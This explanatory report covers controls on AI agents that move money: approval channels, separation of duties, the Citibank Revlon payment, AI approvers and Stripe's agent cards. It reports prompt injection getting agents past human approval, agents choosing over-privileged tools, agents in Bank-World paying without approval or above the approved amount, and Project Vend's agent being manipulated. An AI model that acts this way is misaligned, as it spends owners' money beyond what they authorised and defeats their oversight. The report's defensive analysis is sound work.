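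A third-party Mercury connector listed on Glama, a directory of tools for agents, includes both commands. Its description says that the company's approval policy determines whether a direct payment waits for approval. Mercury's documentation contradicts this, so a company that relied on the description could have an agent that pays without approval.

An agent's other route to releasing money may not look like a payment tool. Mercury's *Security best practices* warns that an injection could lead an agent to approve an employee's expense claim, which Mercury would then pay without a further check. Mercury's newer overview says that a person must now confirm these approvals in the app. Arvanaghi explains that Meow controls card purchases through spending limits and merchant restrictions instead of requiring approval for each one, so an agent that can only draft transfers can still spend up to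 the limit of any card it holds.

An agent with both tools may well choose the more powerful one. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) found that 6 of 11 models chose over-privileged tools in more than 30% of cases across 544 scenarios, a result cited by Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa. The models were given simulated tasks in areas such as business, healthcare and software. Each task came with six tools that could complete it, three of which had more power than it needed. In one scenario, the agent had to record an employee's new manager. It could use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database, which skipped the usual checks. The ordinary tools at first returned temporary errors. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the model used a powerful tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones.

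Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, made an over-privileged choice in 64.9% of scenarios, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each did so in fewer than 10%. Errors made such choices more likely. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

These were simulations, and newer models may behave differently. The effect of errors still matters for payments, because an approval request can expire before anyone answers it. Meow's default waiting time is five minutes according to Crawford and 60 minutes according to the later guide. An agent that also has a send tool might treat an expired request as a fault and pay directly. Even with only the draft tool, it might queue the same payment twice, so Mercury advises checking for an existing request before creating another.

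Yang and colleagues found that instructing models to use the least powerful tool helped, but less so after tools had failed. Extra training worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler remedy on the same 544 scenarios, labelling each tool with its type of access and a privilege score from 1 to 10. At best, combining labels with an instruction raised the share of scenarios that a model completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. In the other scenarios, the model either used a powerful tool or did not finish. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels can complement enforcement but not replace it.

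Draft-only access is easy to enforce because the owner can give the agent a key that cannot send money. Mercury's *Getting Started* describes custom keys that work only for chosen commands, including a key that can only request payments. The ordinary read-and-write key is unsuitable for a draft-only agent because it can send payments without an administrator's approval.

### An approval channel the agent cannot use

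A person must approve payments through a channel that the agent cannot use. If the agent can answer the approval request, anyone who controls the agent can also approve the payment. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues at Cornell Tech and Yale, 2026) tested ten models in three settings. Prompt injection could get an agent past human approval with seven of the models in each of two settings and with five in the third.

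Some of Meow's approval channels meet this rule more easily than others. A text message meets it if the agent has no access to the phone or its messages. Crawford also lists Slack and email, which many companies connect to their agents for other work. Arvanaghi adds Claude, which may be the program that runs the agent. An approval given there is safe only if separate software collects the person's answer and the agent cannot supply it. An owner who cannot confirm that should choose another channel.

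Mercury does not accept a confirmation in the chat as approval, so the person has to open Mercury and approve the payment there. That protection could fail if the agent controls a browser where the person is already logged in. The approver should use a phone or computer that the agent cannot operate.

Mercury also bars the person who created an API key from approving payments queued with that key, even if the company has turned off its separation-of-duties setting. A founder who is the only person with permission to send money therefore has to add a colleague or use the direct command, which has no approval step. Mercury's connection for AI tools is a better choice for that founder, because it lets the person who requested a payment approve it in Mercury. No second person reviews the payment, but the agent still cannot release the money.

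## Dual control among people: Citibank's Revlon payment of 2020

Citibank required three people to review certain wire payments, and in August 2020 all three approved one that sent out nearly $900 million by mistake. People entered and approved the payment in conventional loan software, with no AI involved. The lawsuits that followed left an unusually detailed record of what each person saw and believed.

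### How the money left

In 2016 the cosmetics company Revlon borrowed $1.8 billion from a large group of lenders, with repayment due in September 2023. Citibank was the loan's administrative agent, the bank that collects the borrower's payments and passes them on to the lenders. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, later heard the case, and its opinion, *In re: Citibank August 11, 2020* (2022), describes the payment based largely on the trial judge's findings.

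On August 11, 2020, five lenders were exchanging their shares of the loan for shares of a newer one. Revlon had to pay those five the interest that had built up and, for convenience, chose to pay every lender's interest, about $7.8 million in total. The principal still outstanding, about $894 million, should have stayed inside the bank.

In Flexcube, Citibank's loan program, the easiest and perhaps only way to pay the interest and remove the five lenders was to enter a full repayment of the loan and divert the principal to a "wash account", an internal account that keeps the money in the bank. By default, Flexcube sent any payment out as a wire. Under the bank's manual, staff had to enter the wash account in three fields, named FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, to hold back the principal.

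The payment also had to pass Citibank's "six-eye" procedure, a version of maker-checker with a third person. A maker enters the payment, a checker verifies it, and an approver reviews the work of both. The maker that day was Santhosh Kuppusamy Ravi and the checker was Arokia Raj, the team manager. Both worked for the technology company Wipro and handled only Citibank matters. The approver was Vincent Fratta, a Citibank senior manager in Delaware.

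All three believed that setting the PRINCIPAL field was enough. Ravi set it, left the other two fields alone, and emailed Raj at 5:45 p.m. that the principal was going to the wash account and the interest to the lenders. Raj reviewed the entry and sent Fratta much the same description. Fratta answered, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash." As Raj took the final steps, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, without giving the amount. Raj expected the interest to leave, so he clicked "YES".

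Flexcube then sent 315 lenders their shares of $893,944,008.52 in principal, along with the interest. Revlon had supplied the money for the interest, but the principal came from Citibank's own funds.

### Two years to recover it

Raj found the error the next morning, during a routine comparison of the previous day's credits and debits. Citibank began asking for the money back at about 2:25 p.m., about 20 hours after the wires went out. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned roughly $385 million, but ten investment managers, acting for 126 lenders, refused to return about $500 million. The loan had been trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so these lenders had received far more than they could have got by selling.

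Citibank sued, and the trial court quickly barred the managers from moving the disputed money. New York law generally requires people to return money paid to them by mistake. But a 1991 ruling by the state's highest court, *Banque Worms*, allows a creditor to keep a mistaken payment of a debt if the creditor did nothing to mislead the payer and had no notice of the mistake. In February 2021 Judge Jesse Furman applied that exception and ruled for the managers. Each lender had received exactly what Revlon owed it, and Furman found that the managers had reasonably believed the payments were deliberate.

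The payments matched the debt to the penny, but this was weaker evidence of an intent to repay than it seemed. Flexcube had calculated a full repayment, so the amounts would have matched whether or not anyone meant to pay the debt.

The Second Circuit Court of Appeals vacated the ruling on September 8, 2022, for two reasons. The debt was not due for another three years, so the lenders were not yet entitled to the money. They also had enough warning signs that a prudent investor with something to lose would have asked about the payment. They had received no advance notice of a repayment, and Revlon appeared insolvent and had no evident reason to pay full price for debt it could have bought back cheaply. Four days before the payment, Revlon had offered to exchange some other notes to stop the 2016 loan from falling due early, which would have been pointless if it was about to repay the loan.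 The court observed that a phone call to Citibank would have revealed the mistake, but none of the ten managers made one.

All ten lenders agreed in December 2022 to return the money, according to Insurance Journal's *Citi, Revlon Lenders Reach Deal Over $500M Accidental Payment* (2022). Judge Furman then dismissed the case, though Bloomberg (2022) reported that he allowed 60 days to reopen it if the settlement fell through. Banking Dive reported that about three quarters of the payments had already been returned.

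Citibank had advantages that the victim of a tricked agent would probably lack. It knew who had received the money, and the recipients were established firms that obeyed a court order not to move it. Even so, recovery took more than two years and depended on an appeal that Citibank could have lost.

### What a second person can stop

Maker-checker works well against one dishonest person. Suppose a maker enters his own bank account in place of a lender's. He cannot release the payment himself, and a checker who compares the account with the lender's details on file will see the mismatch. A thief who has stolen the maker's password would also have to recruit or deceive the checker, and under a six-eye rule a third person as well. The procedure also catches many slips. If the maker mistakenly types $78 million for the interest, the checker can find the correct figure in the interest schedule.

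This protection depends on the checker having something reliable to compare with the maker's entry. Raj and Fratta knew what Revlon wanted, but to find the error they also had to know what Flexcube would do with two untouched fields. They were wrong about this in the same way as Ravi. Raj directed Ravi's work and Fratta ran the team, so the mistake could easily have spread among them. Extra approvals add little when everyone makes the same mistake, so a fourth reviewer from the same team would probably have approved the payment too.

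More careful reading would not have helped much either, and approval fatigue cannot explain the mistake. Even after the money was gone, when the team had every reason to check again, they still believed they had set up the payment correctly. On the morning of August 12, Fratta wrote to the bank's technology staff that the screens had led his team to expect the principal to stay in the wash account. He also warned colleagues that Flexcube was not working properly. Only later that day did he learn that the software had done what its settings required.

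Raj's part in the discovery shows how much depended on the information he saw. He approved the payment on Tuesday evening. On Wednesday he started his routine review at about 9:00 a.m., and at 9:37 he wrote to Fratta that the principal seemed to have gone out. He had the same training and the same false belief about Flexcube as the day before, but he was now looking at money that had left the bank instead of the settings for a payment.

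The Revlon case can show how three honest reviewers came to approve a payment that none of them intended, but a single failure can't establish how often the six-eye procedure failed or prove that it was useless. Fratta said the bank could process hundreds of wires a day through Flexcube, according to Asia Insurance Post, and the lawsuit concerned only one of them. Nobody has published a count of the bad payments that checkers and approvers stopped. Vincent Farrell, who ran Citibank's loan operations in North America, testified that he could not recall anyone mistakenly paying Citibank the entire principal of a loan during his two-decade career.

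### What an approval screen must show

In effect, Fratta approved a sentence in an email about where the principal was going, but Flexcube acted on a set of fields, and nothing in the procedure ensured that the two matched. Information Age similarly argues that the software obscured the effects of the user's choices.

An approver therefore needs to see the result of a payment before releasing it. For the Revlon payment, a few lines would have been enough:

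| Money leaving the bank | What Revlon wanted | What Flexcube was about to send |
|---|---|---|
| Interest, from Revlon's money | $7.8 million | $7.8 million |
| Principal, from Citibank's own money | None | $893.9 million |
| Total, to 315 lenders | $7.8 million | About $901.7 million |

Nobody would need to understand the FRONT and FUND fields to see that something was wrong with the last column.

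The screen has to show more than the amount. At 6:53 p.m., after the payment, Ravi sent Raj screenshots that listed both the $7.8 million and the $894 million under the heading "Amount Paid". Ravi noticed nothing wrong because he thought the larger sum had gone into the wash account. The screen also has to show where each sum is going, with both the name and the account number for a payment to an outsider.

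It should also show the source of the funds. Revlon had sent enough for the interest and nothing for the principal. BTW Media argues that the strongest missing safeguard was a comparison between the borrower's money and the planned payment, which would have exposed a gap of almost $894 million before release. The bank could go further by letting an interest payment draw only on an account holding the borrower's money. The wire would then have failed for lack of funds, even with three mistaken approvals. This would apply least privilege to the source account, where the software could reach far more than the $7.8 million the job needed.

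For an agent's draft, the bank's software should produce this display from the instruction it is about to execute. The agent's summary is poor evidence even when no attacker has influenced it, because a summary can be honest and clear but still wrong, as Ravi's email was. A bank could instead do a trial run that calculates every transfer without sending it, as Ghosh's wallet system did when it simulated each transaction.

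The approval must then apply to the exact values shown on the screen, including the source account. Tying it to the software's settings is not enough. Nobody changed the Revlon settings between Fratta's approval and the release, so a digest of them would have matched and the money would still have gone out.

Large batches make this harder, because few people will read 315 lines. The screen can first show the total, the number of payees and the source of the money, then list any unusual payees or amounts. The approval should still cover every line, including those the approver did not open.

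### Would an agent have made this mistake?

A clerk's error in an awkward loan program may have little to do with language models. An agent with access to the manual might have set all three fields correctly. Unlike clerks, agents are also open to prompt injection. The Revlon case provides no evidence about how often an agent would fill in a form wrongly.

But an approver faces the same difficulty whether a person or an agent fills in the form. If an agent had left the same two fields untouched, Raj and Fratta would have reviewed the same entry, and Raj would have clicked through the same warning. Because the display showed only the settings, they could not have told whether the agent had misread the manual or an attacker had told it to leave the fields alone.

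A small business could have the same problem with ordinary software. Suppose a bakery's agent has to pay a $1,850 instalment on an oven, and the lender's payment form pays off the whole $41,000 balance unless the user selects a different option. The agent misses the option and describes its draft as "oven instalment, $1,850". If the owner sees only that description beside an "Approve" button, adding a second approver who sees the same thing is unlikely to help. The owner can catch the error alone if the bank's screen shows $41,000 leaving the bakery's main account.

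The bakery's lender would probably refund the overpayment, but the display matters even more when the agent has followed a stranger's instructions, because a criminal would keep the money.

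## A second AI model as the approver

A small company may not have a second employee to review every payment, so it might give the job to another AI model. One agent would read the invoice and prepare the payment, and the second would approve or refuse it. Microsoft's *Single agent or multiple agents*, a guide for companies planning to use agents, lists this division of work as a reason to build two agents instead of one. It notes that financial services often require one agent to prepare transactions and another to validate them.

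A model approver can answer in seconds, at any hour and at low cost. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), decisions by a hosted model cost an average of 22 cents each. At that price, checking 60 invoices would cost about 13 dollars, although the most expensive model in the test cost roughly 400 times as much as the cheapest. A model also doesn't get tired, whereas the testers who reviewed commands for Claude Code missed more of the dangerous ones as a session went on.

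Microsoft also describes the drawbacks of a second agent. Each handoff adds delay, the second agent has to reprocess much of the same material, and the company using the agents has more credentials to protect. Microsoft warns in its guide that separate roles, such as planner and reviewer, do not automatically require separate agents, because one agent can often play both. Using one agent for both roles is unsuitable for payments, because it could then approve its own drafts.

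### A gate made of fixed rules

Jing, an independent researcher, applied separation of duties to agents that run commands on a computer. The system has four roles. A planner drafts an action. A policy gate allows it, denies it or refers it to a person, and treats silence as a refusal. An executor runs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the decision record on a schedule. Only the planner has to be a language model. The gate is ordinary code with 17 rules, stored where the agent cannot change them.

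An approval covers the exact contents of the file that is about to run, and it works only once. Jing added both conditions after tests showed that one early version let an attacker change a file after approval and another let an approval be reused. In the finished system, checking the file's contents just before execution raised the number of these attacks blocked from 19 to 28 out of 31.

The full benchmark had 313 cases. The main results come from 117 attempts to disguise a forbidden command and from 54 harmless tasks.

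| Setup | Disguised attacks let through | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full four-role system | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full system plus a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

In a sandbox, the operating system restricts which files a program can change. This limits what any action can do, whether or not the action is sensible, so the closest equivalent in payments is a spending cap. Separating the roles and checking actions against rules still let almost a third of the attacks through, and least privilege stopped most of those. The sandbox also caused all six refusals of harmless tasks, because its list of permitted folders did not match the gate's. A company would have a similar problem if its own software accepted a supplier that was missing from the bank's allowlist.

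The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing tested the real sandbox, attacks took effect in 5 of the 66 usable tests (7.6%). The close match is partly luck, since the simulation had not predicted that any of those five attacks would succeed.

Jing also asked three models to judge 150 of the cases and told them to require explicit approval before anything dangerous. Together they let through 78.1% of the dangerous operations. This figure may make the models look worse than they are, because Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent would grant its own request. One model never refused outright, but about a third of its answers across all the cases were requests for confirmation. A person answering those requests could have stopped some of the dangerous operations.

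The models were also inconsistent. Jing put each case to each model five times, and the answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. Unlike a fixed rule, which gives the same answer each time, an AI approver may therefore reject a false invoice and then approve it when a criminal resubmits it.

Jing's study is good evidence for putting a separate check between an agent and its powers, but weaker evidence for using a second model as that check, because the gate that worked was not a model. The tests ran on a single Windows machine, involved no payments and excluded collusion between agents. Jing suggests adding a model to handle questions of context while leaving the final decision to the rules, but did not test that combination.

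### Agents that approve each other's requests

Kovrr's *Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) sets out the main objection to AI approvers. Separation of duties works among people because an employee cannot approve their own request. Kovrr, which sells software for overseeing AI, writes that agents "can, by routing through each other." In its example, one agent can draft payment instructions, a second can validate their format, and a third can submit validated instructions. Each permission looks modest in a review, but together they create a power to pay that nobody granted. If the first agent can direct the other two, it can send the money on its own decision.

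Kovrr's remedy is to separate the identities that propose payments from those that approve them, with no chain of delegation between the two groups. A payment agent therefore must not be able to start the approver, write its instructions, choose which approver handles a request or use the approver's key. The bank's software should send the draft directly to the approver.

The bank also has to enforce the approver's decision, because agents don't always wait for it. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on work at simulated banks, where some payments needed approval through a queue. On the nine audited tasks, agents executed the payment in 255 attempts, and in 41 of those they paid without approval or paid a different amount from the one approved. Gemini 4 Argon did so in 17 of 64 attempts, GPT-6.1 Sol in 13 of 63, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11 of 61 and Grok 4.7 in none of 67. In one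 attempt, Gemini had approval for $43,650, read that its request for a larger sum was still pending, and transferred $51,800 anyway.

Some models also skip approvals in simpler purchases. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) reports that 10 of 18 models sometimes left out a confirmation step at checkout, at rates between 0.01% and 5.45%. Even a rate of 0.01% is a reason to have the bank refuse any payment that lacks a matching approval, whether the approver is a model or a person.

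### The manager model in Project Vend

Two agents with properly separated powers may still make the same misjudgments. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which the company and Andon Labs had a version of Claude, called Claudius, run a small office shop. In the first phase the shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claudius into discounts and free goods. For the second phase, Anthropic added another Claude agent, Seymour Cash, as manager, and Cash told Claudius that all financial decisions needed Cash's approval.

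Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Many of the requests may have been reasonable, so an approval rate of almost 90% does not prove that Cash was careless. The effect on the shop's money is better evidence. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, each of which cost the shop the full price of an item. A cap on the total value of all concessions would have covered refunds and store credits too.

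The shop started to make money in the second phase, but Anthropic had also upgraded the models and given Claudius better tools. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have improved despite the manager, Cash. It noted that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, as one would expect since both ran on the same underlying model. When an employee proposed fixing a price in advance for onions to be bought in January, both agents were ready to agree. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

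Claudius could also be misled about who its manager was. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee persuaded it that a member of staff had been elected chief executive, and the experimenters had to reinstate Cash. Separating the roles achieves nothing if an agent can be persuaded to accept a new approver, so the approver's identity has to be fixed in software that the agents' conversations cannot change.

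Anthropic found procedures more useful than the manager. It required Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before making an offer, which led to higher prices and more realistic delivery dates. Claudius also had no access to a payment interface, so a person still had to check each purchase.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

The value of a second approver depends on how often both approvers make the same mistake. Suppose each misses 5% of false invoices, and the company pays a false invoice only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.25% of false invoices (5% × 5%), so the second approver catches 95% of the false invoices that the first misses.

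The correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho) measures how far the errors coincide. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both approvers miss exactly the same invoices. For two approvers with the same error rate, ρ equals the share that both miss, minus p², divided by p(1 − p). Rearranging gives

share that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at 5% and ρ at 0.6, the probability that both models err is 0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.031, or about 3.1%. If their errors were independent, it would be 0.25%, less than a twelfth of that.

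| Correlation between errors | Share that both miss | Payments per 1,000 false invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 2 or 3 |
| 0.16 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 0.39 | 2.1% | 21 |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 31 |
| 1 | 5.0% | 50 |

The three middle values come from measurements. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs. Buying the second approver from a different company therefore does not guarantee that its errors will be independent of the first model's.

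Adding more models helped little. By Kohli's estimate, the nine models provided about as much information as two independent voters, and at the same average correlation, no number of models could provide more than the equivalent of 2.6 independent voters. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Kohli's task was not invoice checking, and it included many sentences on which people disagree, so the correlations for payments could be higher or lower. The 5% error rate is only an illustration. A criminal who can test forgeries will send one that tends to succeed, which could raise both the error rate and the correlation.

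A second approver also stops more genuine payments. If each approver wrongly refuses 3% of genuine invoices and either refusal blocks the payment, two independent approvers will block 5.9% of them. If these errors also have a correlation of 0.6, the two will block about 4.2%. A company that adds a similar model accepts more delays in return for a modest reduction in fraud.

### Another source instead of another vote

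Suppose again that a criminal has changed the account number on Northgate's invoice for 80 chairs. A second model that reads only the invoice will see the same plausible document as the first. An approver that also opens the vendor record, even if it is a weaker model, has a chance to catch the fraud because the criminal did not change the account number there. Citibank's three reviewers had no such second source, since they all relied on the same mistaken idea of what the settings would do.

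*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) finds that AI approvers reading the same source tend to fail together. It recommends counting the independent sources behind an approval instead of the votes.

Adding a different kind of check can improve on the votes of several models. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven models vote on whether pieces of code were correct. When the vote was 4 to 3, Shu replaced one majority vote with the result of running some tests on the code. This raised overall accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%. The tests alone were more accurate than the combination, at 87.6%, but they had a built-in advantage because they came from the same set of tests that defined the correct answers. Shu does not attribute the gain to independence as such.

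In Shu's seven-model vote, replacing one vote cannot change the result when five or more models agree, as they did on about 84% of the code samples. If a payment system counted a comparison with the vendor record as one vote among several, a confident majority of invoice readers could outvote it. A mismatch in the bank details should therefore stop the payment by itself.

Like a human approver, the second model has to read the record, not the first agent's summary of it. Kovrr warns that when agents share a memory, one agent can store a wrong account number and the others will treat it as fact. An approver that looks up the account in that shared memory is checking the first agent's work against information the same agent may have stored.

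### Dividing the checks among rules, a model and a person

Fixed rules can compare two account numbers without a language model. They can also compare the amount with the order, look for duplicates, enforce the cap and confirm that the approval matches the payment. These checks should come first because they take very little compute and instructions in an invoice cannot override them.

A second model is more useful for questions that are hard to write as rules, such as whether the work described on an invoice falls within the contract. The most direct evidence comes from medicine. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,638 runs in which six agents filled in simulated radiology records. With only access permissions in place, 19.4% of runs contained a serious error, such as recording a finding on the wrong side of the body. Adding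 eleven fixed rules reduced this to 16.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding an AI checker to the rules reduced it to 13.2%.

The checker could catch errors of meaning, such as a possible diagnosis recorded as a definite one, but it left most of the serious errors in place. This may be partly because it was a fairly small model and read the same documents as the agents. Between 64% and 68% of the actions that the safeguards blocked would have caused no violation. But the agents could revise a blocked action twice, and they completed about as many tasks correctly as before.

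Because of those needless blocks, most of the queue would be false alarms if every refusal went to an employee, and approval fatigue would return. The software can instead send a draft with a missing order number back to the agent for correction, up to a set number of attempts. A draft with changed bank details should go straight to a person, because the agent might remove the mismatch without anyone calling the supplier.

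Each checker also needs a specific job. In experiments reported in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), a single agent scored about 24 percentage points higher on safety than a team. Agents in teams tested their work less often and were less likely to fix a harm they had discovered. Naming one agent as safety lead removed much of the difference. An AI approver should therefore be solely responsible for answering a specific question, such as whether the contract covers the charge, instead of being told generally to review the payment.

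The model's approval should never override a rule. The model should be able to refuse a payment or refer it to a person, so its mistakes mostly cause delays. New payees, changed bank details and large sums should still go to a person, who can call the supplier. Only people should be able to edit the vendor record or raise a cap.

The company should limit payments made without a person's approval to an amount it could afford to lose if both models were wrong, since the second model's agreement may add little to the first's. Under a limit of 500 dollars, a 90-dollar phone bill that matches the vendor record could go out at once. A 400-dollar charge for "consulting" from the same phone company would pass the cap and the account check, but the second model could check it against the contract, which covers only phone service, and hold the payment for a person. Northgate's 18,400-dollar invoice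 would go to a person because it exceeds the limit, and the rule on bank details would have stopped it anyway.

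## Cards limited by merchant, amount and time: Stripe's cards for agents

In April 2026 Stripe opened its card-issuing tools to agents and announced the launch in a post titled *Giving agents the ability to pay*. The cards are virtual, so each consists only of a number, an expiry date and a security code. A business can create a card for a single agent or a single purchase, and set separate limits on each card.

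### Card numbers, seller tokens and network tokens

The simplest of these credentials is a single-use card. The business sets how many payments a card may make, and Stripe cancels the card when it reaches that number, according to Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls*. Only successful payments count, so if Stripe declines a 25-dollar charge for lack of funds, the card can still be used to pay someone else 10 dollars, after which Stripe cancels it. A thief who gets the card number before the first successful payment can still use it, so the card also needs a limit on the amount.

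A Shared Payment Token hides the card number from the seller. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a token that works for one seller, up to a maximum amount, until it expires or the agent revokes it. A thief who copies the token cannot spend it with another seller. The token is close to the capability that Hardy proposed as a remedy for the confused deputy. Stripe's record of each token also shows how much the seller has collected. The sample in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object* shows nothing collected out of a maximum of 10 dollars.

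However, the agent's side chooses the seller and the maximum amount. If the language model makes that choice, a prompt injection could lead it to create a token that pays a criminal's shop. Either a person should set the seller and the amount, or software that the model cannot change should take them from the order.

Visa and Mastercard issue their own agent tokens. A network token stands in for the card number, and only the network or the issuer can translate it back. In American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*, Stripe's Viraj Gupta describes tokens that Stripe obtains from either network, which are "scoped to the customer's intent" and which an agent can use with many sellers. These tokens suit a trip that needs a flight, a hotel and a taxi. But the protection depends on how precisely someone can turn an intent such as "book my trip to Denver" into rules that a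 network can enforce.

Network tokens can also carry tight limits. Ramp, which sells corporate cards, builds its Agent Cards on Visa's tokens. Each card works for one agent and one transaction, and the business can cap the amount and lock the card to one vendor, according to Ramp's *Virtual cards for AI agents*. An agent can still buy the wrong item from an approved vendor, so Ramp overstates the protection when it writes that limiting a card to a single transaction "eliminates any risk of error or overspending".

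Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines, announced in June 2026, is meant for a different use. Mastercard expects agents to buy services from each other continuously, sometimes for a fraction of a cent. A cap on each charge offers little protection when payments are that small, so the owner mainly needs a cap on total spending.

| Credential | Who can charge it | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Single-use virtual card | Any merchant that the card's rules permit | One payment, up to the card's cap |
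| Shared Payment Token | One seller | Maximum amount and expiry |
| Network token through Stripe | Many sellers | The customer's intent |
| Network token through Ramp | One vendor, if the business locks the card | One transaction, up to a cap |

### One purchase, from issue to settlement

Stripe's *Issuing for agents* includes sample data for a $99 charge from a shop called Acme Supplies, in the computer equipment category. A school's agent might make a similar purchase to replace a broken keyboard.

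The school's own software creates the card and restricts it to computer-equipment shops. It uses the spending limits in Stripe's example, 100 dollars per charge and 1,000 dollars a month. It also attaches a note to the card with the order number and the name of the permitted shop. The agent receives only the card details, which it enters at Acme's checkout.

Acme's request travels through the card network to Stripe. Stripe's *Issuing authorizations* describes the checks that follow. Stripe confirms that the school's balance covers the charge, that the card is active and that its spending limits allow the purchase. It then sends the shop's name, category and location, the amount and the note to the school's server, and waits two seconds for an answer. The server compares the shop and the amount with the order and approves the charge. Stripe sets aside 99 dollars and, if the card is single-use,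 cancels it.

Acme then captures the money. Merchants normally do so within 24 hours, though hotels, airlines and car rental companies can take up to 31 days, according to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*. Stripe deducts the final amount from the school's balance and creates a record that the school's software can match to the order.

If the school lets the agent keep a reusable card with the same limits, the following charges might arrive over a month. The last column shows the result of applying the limits alone, before any check by the school's server.

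| Charge | Already approved that month | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $99 keyboard from Acme | $0 | Passes |
| $140 monitor from Acme | $99 | Declined, above $100 |
| $60 lunch at a restaurant | $99 | Declined, wrong category |
| $80 of cables from an unknown computer shop | $99 | Passes |
| The $140 monitor, billed as two charges of $70 | $179 | Both pass |
| $90 headset from Acme, late in the month | $930 | Declined, total would reach $1,020 |
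| $60 mouse from Acme, the same day | $930 | Passes |

The monitor purchase goes through once the shop splits the bill into smaller charges, so a cap per charge needs a cap on total spending as well. The cable purchase goes through because Stripe does not enforce the note about Acme. It passes the note to the school's server, and only the server compares it with the shop's name.

Stripe's guide for agents describes the monthly cap as "rolling", but its page on spending controls suggests that the cap resets each calendar month. If so, a thief could spend two months' caps, 2,000 dollars in total, around midnight on October 31.

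Stripe limits a new card to 500 dollars a day if the owner sets no spending limits. The school set its own and so lost this default, perhaps without knowing it. Ten charges of 100 dollars could now use up the month's allowance in an afternoon. A daily limit of 200 dollars would spread the same theft over at least five days and give someone time to notice.

A burst of charges could still exceed the daily limit because Stripe's running totals lag. If 40 charges of 100 dollars arrive before the total updates, all of them could go through, for a total of 4,000 dollars. The school could have its server keep an exact count and refuse the eleventh charge, or it could keep less money in the balance that funds the card.

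### A category is not a merchant

A category code describes a type of business. Stripe's example of a card for a travel-booking agent permits airlines and hotels, so it declines a charge from a restaurant. But it permits every airline and hotel unless the owner also restricts the card by country. A planted message on a booking site could steer the agent to a different hotel, or to a criminal who has registered as a hotel.

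A rule that names the merchant is tighter than one that names a category. Card networks give merchants identifying numbers, and Checkout.com lets a business restrict a card by that number as well as by category (*Card controls*, 2025). Stripe has a similar control, but only in private preview, so businesses outside the preview have to check the merchant on their own servers. The server should not rely on a loose match of names, because a criminal could register a shop called "Acme Supplies Online" to pass as "Acme Supplies".

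An honest agent can run into the same problem. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with one supplier, but whose agent then finds a cheaper quote elsewhere. The purchase is within the spending limit, but nobody at the company has approved the new supplier. A category rule would allow the charge, whereas a merchant rule would stop it so that someone could review the supplier.

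A merchant rule gives much less protection if the merchant sells almost everything. Suppose an office locks its agent's card to a large online marketplace so that the agent can buy paper. The marketplace also sells gift cards and phones, which a thief can easily resell. Stripe's sample request contains the merchant and the amount but no list of goods, so neither Stripe nor the office's server can use it to distinguish $100 of paper from a $100 gift card.

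Ramp lists gift cards among the purchases that category rules prevent, but the rules block them only when the shop is in a forbidden category. If the owner has permitted a marketplace, the agent can buy gift cards there, because the charge carries the marketplace's category whatever is in the basket. The office has to check the order before the agent pays, perhaps through a business account at the marketplace that blocks gift cards. Card limits also don't stop an agent from overpaying a permitted seller for the right goods.

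### Two seconds to answer

The school's server can apply rules that Stripe's settings do not offer, but only if it responds within two seconds. After that, Stripe approves or declines the charge according to a setting that the business chose in advance, as Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* explains. If the school chose approval and its server was overloaded, Stripe would approve the unknown computer shop's charge without the shop being compared with the note. The category and amount limits would still hold, since Stripe applies them before it contacts the server. If a business never sets up a server, Stripe automatically approves any charge that passes Stripe's own checks.

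If the server doesn't answer in time, declining the charge is the safer choice for an agent's card. An outage then delays some legitimate purchases, which the agent can retry later. The business also has to watch for timeouts, because a charge that went through by default looks approved in the records. Stripe advises checking the recorded reason, which shows whether the server answered.

Two seconds is too short for a person to do a review, and probably too short for a language model that has to read a contract, so those reviews have to happen before the agent gets the card.

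Stripe also sends the server a fraud score and the results of checks on whether the buyer entered the right address and security code. Stripe suggests treating a low score and matching details as a sign that the charge is good. These signals are useful against a thief who has only part of a stolen card's details, but they are weaker evidence when an attacker has tricked the agent, because the agent enters the correct address and code.

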